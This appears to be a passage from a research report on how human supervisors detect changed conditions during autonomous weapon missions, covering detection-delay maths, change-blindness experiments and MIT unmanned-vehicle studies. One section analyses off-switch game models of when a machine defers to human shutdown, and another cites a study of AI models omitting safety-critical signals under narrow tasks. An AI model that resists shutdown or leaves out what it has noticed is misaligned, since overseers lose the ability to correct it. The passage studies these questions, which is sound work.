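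| Arrangement | Looks at each system | D | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor, one system | One a minute | 0.5 | 14 minutes |
| One supervisor, ten systems in turn | One every ten minutes | 0.5 | 138 minutes |
| Ten systems, looks four times as informative | One every ten minutes | 2 | 35 minutes |
| Ten systems, half the information filtered out | One every ten minutes | 0.25 | 276 minutes |

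With ten systems and the original camera, the alarm about the refugees would come at 16:30, almost two hours after the munition's time had run out. If a supervisor has ten times as many systems to watch, each look must be ten times as informative to keep the delay the same.

Halme and Koivunen describe a better rule than taking equal turns. The observer stays with one stream of data until its score either reaches the threshold or falls back to zero, and moves on only if it falls to zero. The observer therefore looks just once at most quiet systems but keeps watching a suspicious one. Researchers have proved that this rule is close to the best possible when false alarms must be rare. Using the numbers above for ten systems, a rough calculation puts the delay at about 45 minutes instead of 138. Software could apply the rule by telling the supervisor which screen to stay on, but the delay would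 still be too long for a 40-minute mission.

The rule also assumes that checking one place takes as much time and effort as checking any other. But a drone takes time to fly between places, and *Quickest change detection for UAV-based sensing* (2025) treats both this switching time and the drone's energy use as constraints. A supervisor who changes screens probably loses time too, because it takes a moment to remember what each munition is for.

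*Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (Srivastava, Surana and colleagues, 2013) models a drone that patrols several regions and sends evidence to a human operator, who decides whether each batch shows anything abnormal. Since the operator may be wrong, software treats each yes or no as unreliable evidence and runs Page's test on the answers. It then sends the drone more often to the regions with high scores. The operator's accuracy improves with the time spent on each batch, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Rushing makes each answer less informative, but taking too long lets unread evidence pile up, so the software also suggests how long to spend on each batch.

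The team tried this design in a simulation with four regions. The model includes fatigue, memory and workload, and its simulated operators react most slowly when they have far too much or far too little to do. It leaves out boredom because the team found no model of boredom supported by evidence. This is a serious omission for a supervisor who spends most shifts watching empty roads.

Better sensors raise D, and so does software that combines images from a heat-sensing camera and an ordinary one, if each picks up things the other misses. More pictures of the same kind help less. A program can examine 30 frames a second, but the basic formula assumes that each look is independent of the one before. If a tree hides the refugees in one frame, it will hide them in the next, and 30 frames may contain little more information than one.

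Filtering can reduce D to zero. A designer might save the supervisor's time by sending only pictures in which software has found a carrier. If the refugees are not near a carrier, the pictures contain no information about them, and the supervisor cannot learn from the feed that they are there. An unreliable link has a milder effect. In *Quickest Change Point Detection with Measurements over a Lossy Link* (2025), the delay still follows Lorden's formula, with D replaced by the average information in each packet that arrives. Jamming that halves the number of packets would roughly double the delay.

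For the ceasefire, D is zero for pictures from any camera, and only checking the radio gives any information. For the decoys, a heat-sensing camera could raise D above zero, but only for an observer who compares its pictures with what the planners assumed. A program that learned what was normal from the munition's first few minutes of video would treat the decoys' cold engines as normal and detect no change.

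### When most alarms are false

Lorden's formula measures false alarms per look, but a captain who hears an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be real, which depends heavily on how often missions go out of date.

Suppose conditions change in 2 per cent of missions, and a monitor (a person or a program) raises an alarm in 90 per cent of those missions and 10 per cent of the others. In 1,000 missions, conditions change in 20, and the monitor catches 18 of them. It also raises 98 false alarms in the other 980. Only 18 of the 116 alarms, or about 16 per cent, are real.

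Better detection would hardly increase the share of alarms that are real. A monitor that caught all 20 changes would raise it to 17 per cent, while cutting the false alarm rate from 10 per cent to 2 per cent would raise it to 48 per cent.

The same arithmetic can make a monitor look better in trials than it will in service. To save time, an exercise director might stage a change in every second mission. Then 90 per cent of the monitor's alarms would be correct, and the staff would learn to trust it. In a war where 2 per cent of missions change, five out of six alarms from the same monitor would be false.

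The monitor is still useful. It raises an alarm in about one mission in nine, and if a check takes a minute, few captains would object. The absence of an alarm is also reassuring, since only 2 of the 884 missions without one have changed. The monitor does harm if people get used to false alarms and stop checking, or if each alarm aborts the mission automatically. In the second case, the force gives up 98 sound missions to stop 18 bad ones, which may or may not be worthwhile.

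### What a supervisor's veto is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot built to serve a person would have a reason to leave its off switch working. In the game, the robot proposes an action whose value to the person is uncertain. It can act at once, switch itself off, which has a value of zero, or wait for the person to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

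If the person knows the action's value and chooses rationally, waiting for their decision is never worse than the other options. It is strictly better whenever the action could turn out either good or bad, because the person will allow it if it is good and stop it if it is bad. If the robot's program treats its estimate of the value as certain, waiting has no advantage, and it becomes worse than deciding alone as soon as the person might make a mistake. The argument for an off switch therefore assumes that the machine's objective may be wrong and that the person is reasonably good at telling when it is. The same calculation applies when designers decide whether to fit a loitering munition with an abort command, even though the munition itself has no incentives.

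Suppose a mission has a 90 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −50 because something has changed. Without supervision, its average value is 9 minus 5, or 4. A perfect supervisor stops every bad mission and no good ones, which raises the average to 9.

A fallible supervisor catches some of the bad missions and wrongly stops some of the good ones. Each percentage point of bad missions caught adds 0.05 to the average value, and each percentage point of good missions stopped subtracts 0.09. Supervision therefore helps only if the share of bad missions caught is more than 1.8 times the share of good missions stopped. The monitor from the last example catches 90 per cent of bad missions and stops 10 per cent of good ones, a ratio of 9, and raises the average to 7.6.

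If only 2 per cent of missions go bad, aborting at every alarm from the same monitor is very slightly worse than never aborting. Unsupervised missions are then worth 8.8 on average, and the required ratio rises from 1.8 to 9.8, which is above the monitor's ratio of 9. Having a person check each alarm before stopping the mission could reverse this result by removing most of the false alarms with little loss.

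The result also depends on the value of −50 assigned to a bad mission. If a bad mission means killing a column of refugees, a commander might reasonably set the value at −500, and then almost any competent supervision is worth having. This value can't be derived from the model. Legally, a commander also can't offset excessive harm to civilians in one strike against good results in the others.

Delay also matters here, because a supervisor who recognises a bad mission after the strike is too late to stop it. Someone who needs 138 minutes to notice a change will prevent very few bad outcomes in a 40-minute mission, but may still abort good missions by mistake. By the 1.8 test, such a supervisor could be worse than having no supervisor. This supports giving each supervisor fewer systems, or setting tighter limits before launch, at least as much as it supports removing the supervisor.

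Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that people make mistakes, and note that it would be irresponsible to give a toddler an off switch for the self-driving car taking the child to nursery. But the errors they model are fairly harmless, because the person chooses wrongly less often when more is at stake. With a moderate amount of error, such a person would wrongly stop 27 per cent of the +10 missions and let through fewer than 1 per cent of the −50 ones. The model suits an operator who understands the situation and wavers over close calls, but not one who is looking at another screen when the refugees arrive and will miss them however many there are.

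*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) relaxes this assumption by solving the game for any pattern of human error, so an analyst could in principle use error rates measured in real operators.

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

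| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

Always asking is not the best policy, even when the person supervising the assistant is perfectly rational. If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. A person with the old system then faces an average payoff of −1 and refuses, while a person with the new system faces an average of +2 and agrees, so the overall average is 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the person knows that any question concerns new code, and the overall average rises to 1.75.

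Information is similarly split between the munition, whose sensors cover the road, and the captain, who has the radio. An abort command is most valuable in the ceasefire case, where the captain knows something the munition cannot detect, and least valuable where the evidence is in the munition's sensor data and never reaches the captain.

One way to try to fix this is to send the captain more information. Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can pass on everything it observes, leaving every decision to the person is as good as any other policy. If it can pass on only part of what it observes, more information still never lowers the value that the pair can achieve, but it can make the best policy one in which the AI defers less often. A force could improve its data feed, recalculate the best division of labour, and find that the AI should ask the captain less often.

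### What the models leave out

Page's test needs a description of what the observer will see after the change. *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* (Kartzman, Hawkins and Hale, 2026) loosens this requirement with a method for watching one stream at a time when the size of the change is unknown. The method usually stays with the stream with the strongest evidence of a change but sometimes switches to another at random, less often as time passes. It still looks for a shift in an average, so someone must first choose which average to track. For example, software that only counts vehicles will not detect that the enemy has painted red crosses on them.

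No single limit on the detection delay holds for every possible change. In *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026), the guaranteed maximum delay grows with the inverse square of the shift, so a shift half as large can take four times as long to detect. This maximum grows without limit as the changed data become more like the data before the change.

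Most of these models treat the change as something that happens without anyone trying to hide it, as when a machine part wears out, but an enemy can deliberately make a change harder to notice. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) adapts Lorden's result to an opponent who keeps the changed data close to normal, and closer still when the observer tolerates fewer false alarms. Srivastava and colleagues describe a simpler method, in which an intruder learns the drone's patrol schedule and hides whenever it is due. They suggest visiting regions in a random order. This works against an intruder who relies on the schedule, but not against a company that has deliberately left its carriers under the trees, because the drone sees the same carriers whenever it arrives. An enemy could also stage false alarms, for example by walking a few people in civilian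 clothes past the carriers each time a munition appears, until the captain either stops attacking or starts ignoring the alarms.

The supervisors in these models stop the mission as soon as the evidence crosses the threshold. Real commanders may be reluctant to stop because they have argued for the mission, lost people in preparing it or promised results to a superior. Bolton and Prescott's headquarters, which kept fighting from the original plan as the situation changed, may have had enough information to stop. In Page's test, this reluctance amounts to raising the threshold without telling anyone. If the captain wants twice as much evidence before accepting that there are refugees on the road, the delay doubles from 14 looks to 28, and the alarm comes at 14:40, just as the munition's time runs out.

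## Experiments on spotting changes on military displays

Page's test gathers evidence with every look because the road keeps looking different once the refugees are on it. Many military displays show a change only while it is happening. On a map of symbols, an aircraft that has just turned towards a ship looks the same as one that has been heading for it for an hour. The turn lasts a moment, and afterwards only someone who remembers the old course can tell that the aircraft turned.

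A sudden movement normally draws the eye. If the viewer blinks, looks away or has another window open at that moment, they miss the movement and can find the change only by comparing the display with their memory of it, which people do badly. Since the early 2000s researchers have measured this failure, called change blindness, on military displays, often with students as the operators.

### How much people miss

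In *Visual Change Detection in Digital Military Displays*, Durlach and Chen (2003) had 18 university students watch FBCB2, a digital map that the US Army was already using. It showed at most two symbols: the user's own position, which stayed the same, and one other unit. The students had to report when the other symbol appeared, vanished, moved, changed colour (from friend to enemy, for instance) or changed vehicle type, and when a counter of incoming messages went up.

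Participants noticed every appearance and disappearance. They missed about a quarter of the changes of vehicle type, and nearly half of those between a wheeled vehicle and a Bradley armoured carrier, whose symbols look alike. They also missed more than a quarter of short moves near the edge of the map, where a distant enemy unit would probably appear. They noticed about 90 per cent of increases in the message counter, but took almost eight seconds on average, compared with less than four for symbol changes. This matters for an event like the ceasefire, because news of it would arrive as a message and leave the map unchanged.

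Occasionally a pop-up told the students to do a small task on the same system, such as sending a text message, and the task's windows covered parts of the map. If the symbol changed during the task, or just as the last window closed, they noticed only about half of the changes. The operator in the refugee example was occupied with a second aircraft for six minutes, but these students missed changes during tasks as small as sending a text message, with only one symbol to watch. Durlach and Chen point out that some of their changes were unrealistic, since enemy units do not turn into friendly ones, and that the students did not know the system. The results concern perception, attention and memory, not tactical knowledge.

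Changes are harder to spot on a display with more symbols. In *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events*, DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues (2004) gave participants work like that in a warship's command centre, on a display with eight objects, and asked them to pick out the object that had changed. Participants needed two or more selections on nearly a third of the trials. On 15 per cent, they made three wrong selections and after that did no better than random guessing. The test was fairly generous, because asking participants to find the changed object told them that there was one.

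Changes that happen together are also easier to miss. *Detection of icon appearance and disappearance on a digital situation awareness display* found that people monitoring a military map noticed 79.6 per cent of changes that happened alone and 69.3 per cent of the same changes when two others accompanied them. They caught all three only 37 per cent of the time. This is close to the 33 per cent expected if they noticed each change independently, so most of the drop comes from having three changes to catch. Making a change gradual seems to delay detection more than prevent it. In *Change blindness*, Rodriguez, Jantzi and Smith compared single 17.5-millimetre jumps on FBCB2 with the same distance covered in ten small steps. People were no more likely to notice the jumps, but they reported them faster when they did.

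The most quoted figures come from a simulation of naval air defence. For *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes recruited 35 members of the public to watch about 50 aircraft around a ship. Each 15-minute scenario had an average of 36 changes to report, such as an aircraft descending suddenly, leaving an air lane or coming within 50 miles. The screen went blank five times per scenario, for 30 seconds or two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving. *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) reports that participants with only the map missed up to 48 per cent of the changes that happened during an interruption. They missed 30 per cent of the changes that happened while they were watching.

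About half of the changes were aircraft crossing one of three range rings drawn around the ship. Participants reported these faster than the other changes. A crossing leaves evidence on the display, because an inbound aircraft just inside a ring has almost certainly just crossed it. The refugee column also leaves evidence, since the people stay on the road, but a vehicle that changes direction among forty others leaves very little.

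When unaided participants found a change, they took 17 seconds on average if they had been watching and 23 seconds if it had happened during an interruption. But St. John and colleagues did not count the time when the screen was blank. The detection delay is measured from the change itself, so it was well over two minutes for a change at the start of a two-minute interruption, and many changes were never found.

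People also overestimate their ability to spot changes. In *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, Smallman and St. John describe an earlier experiment in which undergraduates used display tools comparable to those of US Navy operators. The students correctly identified 34 per cent of the critical changes, and their confidence in their ability fell by 26 per cent after they tried the task. A staff that has never measured how many changes it misses may see no need for help.

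The share of changes missed in these experiments ranges from zero to about two thirds, depending on the number of symbols, the kind of change, the interruptions and the scoring. No single figure, including 48 per cent, is therefore a reliable estimate of how often the captain's operator will miss changes.

### How a change-history table works

Smallman and St. John's remedy was a software tool called CHEX (short for "Change History EXplicit"), which tracks every aircraft. Whenever an aircraft makes a change that is on a list of significant ones, CHEX adds a row to a table beside the map, with the time, the aircraft's number and a few words such as "increased speed". Clicking on the row circles the aircraft on the map and highlights any other rows about it. Someone returning from an interruption can read what happened instead of trying to reconstruct it.

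St. John and colleagues compared CHEX with three other aids and with the bare map, with about seven people in each group.

| Aid | What the user had | Changes reported | Average time, watching / after an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The current map | 60% | 17 s / 23 s |
| Replay | The missed period at 20 times normal speed | 60% | 22 s / 32 s |
| Replay with markers | The same, with red triangles on changed aircraft | Nearly 80% | – |
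| Markers on the live map | Red triangles that stayed until the user reported the change | Nearly all | – |
| CHEX | The table, linked to the map | 100% | 1 s / 10 s |

Replay did harm because participants still had to spot the changes they had missed by eye, now at high speed, and watching the replay took time. They never realized this, and used the basic replay about 31 times in the first scenario and just as often in the last.

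A red triangle on the live map shows which aircraft has changed but not how, so users who had these markers guessed, and they made more wrong reports than any other group. In the earlier experiment, users with a plain table of changes did no better when changed aircraft were also circled in red on the map. The circles had a similar weakness because they all looked alike, and they soon cluttered a map with 40 aircraft. St. John and Smallman object to pop-up alerts for related reasons. A pop-up covers part of the map, interrupts the user even for trivial news, and gives little information until the user clicks on it. The two researchers base this objection on design principles and did not test pop-ups in either experiment.

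The perfect score for CHEX should be treated with caution because the table listed exactly the changes that the experimenters were counting. A participant could have scored 100 per cent by copying it out row by row without understanding the map. The experiment shows that people can use a good list, but Smallman and St. John say they did not address whether software can produce one in a real war. They suggest asking operators for criteria, for example that a drop in altitude matters only below 10,000 feet. Such a list has the same weakness as the staff's if-then tables, because a CHEX table for the munition would have a row for the refugees only if someone had decided beforehand that people on the road count as a change.

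A modern AI model could in principle flag things that nobody listed, but it may still fail to report them. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) examines models that leave out safety-critical signals when given a narrow task. It counts an omission only if the model recognises the same signal when the task is open. A model told to find tracked carriers might therefore leave out the refugees even though it can recognise people on a road.

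### The same table in a busier job

Apart from the interruptions, people in the CHEX experiments only had to report changes. Real operators have other work, and *Supporting dynamic change detection* (2016) tested the CHEX table with people who did too. Fifty-one students at Université Laval in Quebec defended a simulated frigate. They used five cues to classify each aircraft as hostile, uncertain or non-hostile, judged how soon the hostile ones would arrive, and fired missiles at them one at a time. They also had to notice when an aircraft they had already classified turned hostile, which happened eight times in each four-minute scenario. Twenty-five of the students had CHEX and 26 did not.

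The table didn't help students notice changes. Those with it missed 14.9 per cent of the critical changes and those without it missed 13.2 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. But hostile aircraft hit the ship significantly more often in the group with the table, and that group rated its mental load higher, at 7.2 out of 10 against 6.3. These students spent only about 2 per cent of their time looking at the table, but it still left them worse off, perhaps because they also had to decide whether to look at it.

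An eye tracker showed that students in both groups looked at nearly nine out of ten critical changes within 15 seconds, either at the aircraft or at its row in the table. With CHEX, however, they more often looked at a change and still failed to respond. The experimenters attributed this to overload. Some of these misses may have been slow decisions, since a change counted as missed if the student took no action on the aircraft within 15 seconds.

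Unlike the original, this version of CHEX made no sound when it added a row, and it logged every change, including the 25 in each scenario that did not matter. Those differences alone might have explained the failure, but in a second experiment the same table helped another 39 students who did not have to sort or shoot. They missed fewer changes, found them faster and reported less mental load than students without the table. The other work therefore seems to have made the table a burden. A shorter list with only the critical changes might still have helped the busy students, but neither experiment tried one.

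This kind of help failed when operators were busiest, which is when they need it most. One possible solution is to give the table to a second person who has no other job. The second experiment suggests that this person would use it well, but the force would have to staff the extra position, and the two people would have to communicate.

### Flagging only what the supervisor has missed

Another way to avoid overload is to show an alert only when the person has not already looked at the change. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, January 2026) tested this with 25 students, most of them officer cadets or veterans. Each commanded the protection of a political convoy driving through hostile territory, using three large screens and a tabletop display, with help from simulated drone operators and an airstrike team. An eye tracker below the main map recorded where the student was looking.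 If, for example, a drone was lost and the student did not look at the relevant part of the screen within three seconds, a message appeared or a box flashed red.

Every student did one trial with the cues and one without, and the experimenters called them away twice in each trial to do map puzzles. The score out of 100 depended on the convoy's remaining health (50 per cent), the time taken (35 per cent) and reporting late airstrikes (15 per cent). Scores were significantly higher with the cues, F(1, 22.85) = 7.19, p = .013. The paper gives no effect size, but the F value and its degrees of freedom imply a partial eta squared of about 0.24, which means the cues account for roughly a quarter of the variation in scores that the other factors in the analysis leave unexplained. That is a large effect by the usual conventions, though an estimate from 25 people is imprecise.

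The benefit appeared only in students who did the trial without cues first. Those who had the cues first scored about the same in both trials (p = .77). Practice could produce this pattern even if the cues help everybody. Suppose the cues add ten points to every student's score and practice adds ten to the second trial. Students who start without cues then improve by 20 points. Students who start with them gain ten from practice and lose ten when the cues disappear, so they seem to get no benefit. Jei and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that the cues help only people who already know the job. They recommend an experiment with separate groups to test which explanation is right.

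Part of the gain may have come from the scoring, because one of the cues flashed around late airstrikes and students earned points for reporting them. The cues also did not make the students significantly faster at their first decision after an interruption. The median time for complex decisions fell from 11 seconds to 7, but times varied so much that this could be chance, and the median for simple decisions rose from 4 seconds to 5. Afterwards, 88 per cent of the participants said they had not noticed the cues. The researchers see this as a sign that the cues were unobtrusive and suggest that people may have used them without being aware of it, but it also makes it harder to say how the cues worked.

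Someone facing the wrong screen will miss a visual cue, so the next experiment added sound. In *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (Jei, Armstrong and Sasangohar, 2026), 35 cadets and veterans did the convoy mission once with visual cues alone and once with a beep and a spoken message added. Scores were about nine points higher with sound, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = .049). There was no trial without cues, so the experiment cannot show that either kind of cue is better than none.

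Participants also noticed 64.3 per cent of major events before any cue, compared with 45.8 per cent in the trial with visual cues alone. This is strange, because the sound played only after they had missed an event or failed to act on it. Jei and colleagues guess that the beeps kept people more alert in general, but they did not measure alertness. Even so, the tool gave cues about equally often in both trials. Since it gave them both when people overlooked an event and when they saw it but did nothing, the researchers conclude that noticing sooner did not lead to deciding sooner. They propose that future tools should also recommend what to do, which might speed up decisions but would also make automation bias more likely.

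### Noticing a change and grasping what it means

St. John and Smallman divide recovery from an interruption into four stages: preparing for the interruption, remembering what one was doing, detecting what has changed, and working out what the changes mean and how to respond. Change blindness studies almost exclusively measure the third stage. In the refugee example, that stage ends at 14:19, three minutes before the captain understands what the people on the road mean for the attack.

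The 2016 frigate task and the convoy missions go further, because participants had to act on what they saw. But they were told beforehand what counted as a threat and what the mission was for, and neither changed. In the air-defence experiment, the instructions were to ignore any aircraft flying along an air lane. That made sense in the simulation, where such aircraft did not matter. But a real enemy who knew the rule would fly along the air lane, so an operator could lose the ship while following the instructions perfectly and scoring 100 per cent. None of these experiments tested whether anyone would question a rule like that.

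The experiments also made changes very frequent. In the air-defence task a reportable change came every 25 seconds on average, and in the frigate task a critical one came every 30 seconds, so participants knew to expect them. *Supporting dynamic change detection* cites research in which people were worse at detecting alerts in places where they did not expect them. If only one mission in fifty goes out of date, a real supervisor may well miss more changes than these students did. Professional training has the opposite effect, and the experiments do not show which effect is larger.

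The convoy simulation could be adapted to test more closely how commanders notice that an objective no longer fits. Halfway through the mission, a radio message could report that the politician has left by helicopter. The map would look the same, and the score would still reward a quick drive with little damage to the vehicles. The experimenters could then time how long the commander takes to ask whether the convoy still needs to go through hostile territory.

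## Experiments on supervising autonomous vehicles when the mission changes

The convoy experiments kept the mission's purpose fixed. Other researchers, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), have changed participants' orders partway through a simulated mission. The participants supervised missiles or unmanned vehicles that steered themselves, and the new orders added targets, cancelled targets or banned attacks.

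In nearly all of these experiments a message announced the change, so participants didn't have to discover it themselves. The results show whether people read the message, understand it and get the vehicles to act on it. They give much less evidence about whether people notice changes that nobody reports.

### Redirecting missiles in flight

Earlier versions of the Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile that can fly more than 1,000 miles, could not be redirected after launch. The newer Tactical Tomahawk accepts orders in flight. In a 2015 test by the Navy and the manufacturer, a missile from the destroyer USS Gridley took a reconnaissance photo and was then redirected to another target, according to Shephard's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting* (2015). This makes the last steps of the chain possible for a missile, but someone now has to watch it and decide whether to redirect it. *The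 tactical Tomahawk conundrum* points out that the upgrade required a system of human control where there had been none, so designers had no operators to learn from.

*The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes an experiment in which 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. They had to divert missiles to urgent new targets while doing other tasks. One screen showed the missiles and targets on a map. The other had a table to help operators choose which missile to divert, and a chat box for messages. With 16 missiles, operators performed significantly worse on three measures and were less aware of the situation. The results suggested that performance drops sharply once an operator is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

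The number 16 doesn't apply to other jobs. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, a paper on a civilian experiment with simulated self-driving vehicles, notes that estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from two to twelve, mainly because the interactions differed in complexity and length. A missile that needs one decision an hour is a much smaller burden than a loitering munition that sends back video of a busy road. The share of time the supervisor is busy is probably a better guide, though that measurement also comes from one kind of task.

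The chat box caused a problem the experimenters had not set out to study. To measure operators' awareness and spare attention, it showed them questions such as how many targets the missiles had destroyed. The experimenters told everyone repeatedly that diverting missiles came first and answering questions came last, but many operators still answered every question before turning to an urgent diversion. Cummings classed operators as "chatty" if they were still answering ten seconds after the alert for a new target, and found that chatty operators had lower overall scores (r = −0.29, p = .008). The correlation is modest, accounting for less than a tenth of the variation in scores, and Cummings calls the analysis exploratory because it was not part of the original design.

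One remedy is software that holds messages back until the operator has finished a decision. Earlier research that Cummings cites found that this made messages less disruptive, and that messages relevant to the current task were less disruptive than irrelevant ones. But the captain would learn of the ceasefire through the same kind of channel, and holding that message for two minutes would add two minutes to the detection delay. To avoid this, the software would have to rank a message about diplomacy as more important to the attack than another report about carriers.

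### Giving the operator control of the planner's objective

The Tomahawk operators chose each diversion themselves. When there are more vehicles, designers often give this work to a planner, a program that assigns vehicles to tasks. A change of orders then has to reach the planner as well as the operator.

Most planners use an objective function, a formula that scores every possible plan, and propose the plan with the highest score. Engineers usually decide in advance which quantities count and how much weight each one gets, so anything they leave out does not affect the score. In an early experiment at MIT, about 35 per cent of participants were frustrated with a planner of this kind. One complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do".

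In the master's thesis *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Clare (2010) tested whether letting operators change the formula during a mission would help. Each participant supervised an unmanned aeroplane, a helicopter, a boat and an armed aircraft. Together the vehicles had to find ten hidden targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. The vehicles divided the tasks among themselves, and the operator could not steer them. But only the operator could identify a target or approve a weapon launch.

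Thirty people took part, ten with each version of the planner:

- The fixed planner tried to assign as many tasks as possible, giving more weight to urgent ones, while keeping delays short. Its users could not change the formula.
- The single-objective planner let its users choose one of five goals at a time: covering new ground, carrying out the searches they had asked for, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets or saving fuel.
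- The multi-objective planner let its users select any combination of the same five goals.

In the two adjustable versions, a goal had a weight of 1 if the operator selected it and 0.05 otherwise. However, destroying hostile targets had a weight of zero unless selected, so that the planner would not plan attacks without permission.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the weights affect the choice of plan. Plan A covers 80 per cent of the unsearched area and tracks 20 per cent of the known targets. Plan B covers 30 per cent and tracks 90 per cent. If the operator selects only area coverage, plan A scores 0.8 + (0.05 × 0.2) = 0.81, and plan B scores 0.3 + (0.05 × 0.9), or about 0.35, so the planner proposes A. If the operator selects only tracking, plan B scores about 0.92 and plan A 0.24, so the planner proposes B and the vehicles behave quite differently, even though nothing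 on the map has changed.

Each participant ran two missions of 20 minutes. In one of them the rules of engagement, which set out priorities and when operators may use force, stayed the same throughout: track every target found and destroy the hostile ones. In the other, a chat message brought new rules every five minutes. Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, the journal article that followed in 2012, list them:

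| Minute | Priorities | Attacks on hostile targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cover as much ground as possible | Forbidden |
| 5 | Search the south-east and south-west, then track known targets | Forbidden |
| 10 | Track every target, then save fuel | Allowed, as third priority |
| 15 | Destroy all hostile targets | Top priority |

Being able to change the objective made no significant difference to overall performance. When the rules changed, users of the fixed planner searched 60 per cent of the area and found 90 per cent of the targets, compared with 61 and 91 per cent for the single-objective planner and 63 and 89 per cent for the multi-objective planner. The groups also did not differ significantly in how much of the time they tracked targets or in how many hostile targets they destroyed, where Clare could compare them.

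With only ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. But Clare acknowledges that the comparison also favoured the adjustable planners, because a fixed formula cannot follow new rules. One possible explanation for the lack of a difference is that users of the fixed planner compensated by hand, since they could still create search tasks, reject a proposed plan or try to add tasks to it.

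The single-objective planner did help when there was only one goal. In the first five minutes, when users were ordered to look for new targets, those with the single-objective planner found an average of 7.0 of the ten targets, compared with 5.8 for those with the fixed planner and 5.9 for those with the multi-objective one.

The experiment's closest measure of how people notice a changed fact was whether they correctly relabelled four unidentified targets. Chat messages during the mission revealed which targets were hostile and which were friendly, and the operator had to correct the labels. When the rules were changing, users of the fixed planner correctly relabelled 47 per cent of the unidentified targets they had found, compared with 77 per cent for users of the single-objective planner and 90 per cent for users of the multi-objective one. Clare and colleagues think that people who could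 change the planner's goals were more engaged in managing them, and so kept better track of events.

This explanation is plausible and the difference is large, but the evidence is fragile. Clare ran about 36 statistical tests, and chance alone would be expected to produce about two positive results. The relabelling result (p = .006) is not significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. After the same correction, users of the multi-objective planner still rated their own performance and confidence significantly higher than users of the fixed planner did. They did not achieve more overall, so their added confidence could be a problem if it made them less likely to ask whether the right goal was among the five.

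All three groups found more targets when the rules changed than when they stayed the same, averaging 90 per cent against 81 per cent. Perhaps the messages reminded people what they were supposed to be doing. If so, a headquarters might help its operators by restating a mission's purpose every so often, even when nothing has changed. But the targets were in different places in the two missions, and Clare could not rule out that one mission was easier.

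These planners could not read the chat messages, so a person had to enter each new rule by selecting options on the screen. Current AI models can read such messages and could reset the planner's weights within seconds. That would save time if the model interpreted the order correctly, but the operator might then pay less attention to orders.

### How operators broke a ban on attacks

For the first ten minutes under the changing rules, operators were not allowed to destroy hostile targets. Three of the ten using the single-objective planner did so anyway, and none of the other 20 did. This planner planned attacks only if the operator selected them, and only the operator could approve a launch, so all three had apparently selected a prohibited attack and then approved it.

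Clare and colleagues think the need for constant adjustment was probably to blame. Users changed the single-objective planner's goal an average of 28 times per mission, compared with 12 times for the multi-objective planner. Someone who wanted the vehicles to both search and track had to keep switching between the two goals, and could select an attack by mistake at each switch. The researchers add that inexperience, poor training or poor design may have contributed.

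The menu may also have made the ban easy to forget. It listed things to pursue but had no place for things to avoid, so the ban existed only in a chat message and in the operator's memory. Locking the launch button until minute ten would have prevented all three attacks, whichever planner people used.

The link with the single-objective planner is plausible but unproven, because it rests on only three cases. If three of the 30 people had broken the rule at random, all three would have been in the same group of ten about 9 per cent of the time.

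The fixed planner did not account for the ban and kept proposing attacks. All ten of its users pressed the cancel button at least once, nine at least twice, and none fired. The outdated planner did no direct harm in this case because a person had to approve every attack and remembered the rule.

The cancel button also changed the target's label from "hostile" to "unknown". When the ban ended, many operators did not change the label back, so the planner had no basis for proposing attacks on those targets. This made the comparison invalid, and Clare had to leave the fixed planner out of the results for hostile targets destroyed under changing rules.

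It also shows how an objective goes out of date. The operators knew that the targets were hostile and that attacks were temporarily banned. They had no way to record both facts in the system, so they recorded something false about the targets, and the false record remained after the ban ended. A staff could do the same by marking a building as a protected site because the commander wants it left alone for a week.

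### Four hours with little to do

Clare's participants had something to do every minute or so. Many real drone missions last 8 to 12 hours, and very little happens for most of that time. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, used the same simulator to study what people do in such conditions.

Thirty people, 43 per cent of them with military experience, each supervised four vehicles for four hours. They sat three to a room with internet access, magazines, snacks and their own phones. They had only four targets to find, at most two of them hostile. The planner prompted them for a decision on a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group.

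The mission required work for 1.9 per cent of the participants' time, but they were busy for 11.4 per cent of it because they created extra searches, requested new plans and edited labels unprompted. The three groups did about the same amount of work, although the planner prompted some groups for decisions three times as often as others. Hart concluded that people are uncomfortable with so little work and invent more.

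The extra work did not hold their attention for long. In video recordings, participants gave the mission their full attention 34 per cent of the time, divided their attention 22 per cent of the time (for instance, by eating while they watched), and did not watch at all for the remaining 44 per cent. Full attention declined over the first three hours and then levelled off. The participants knew they were on camera and that the best performer would win a $250 gift card, so a crew on a routine night shift might do worse.

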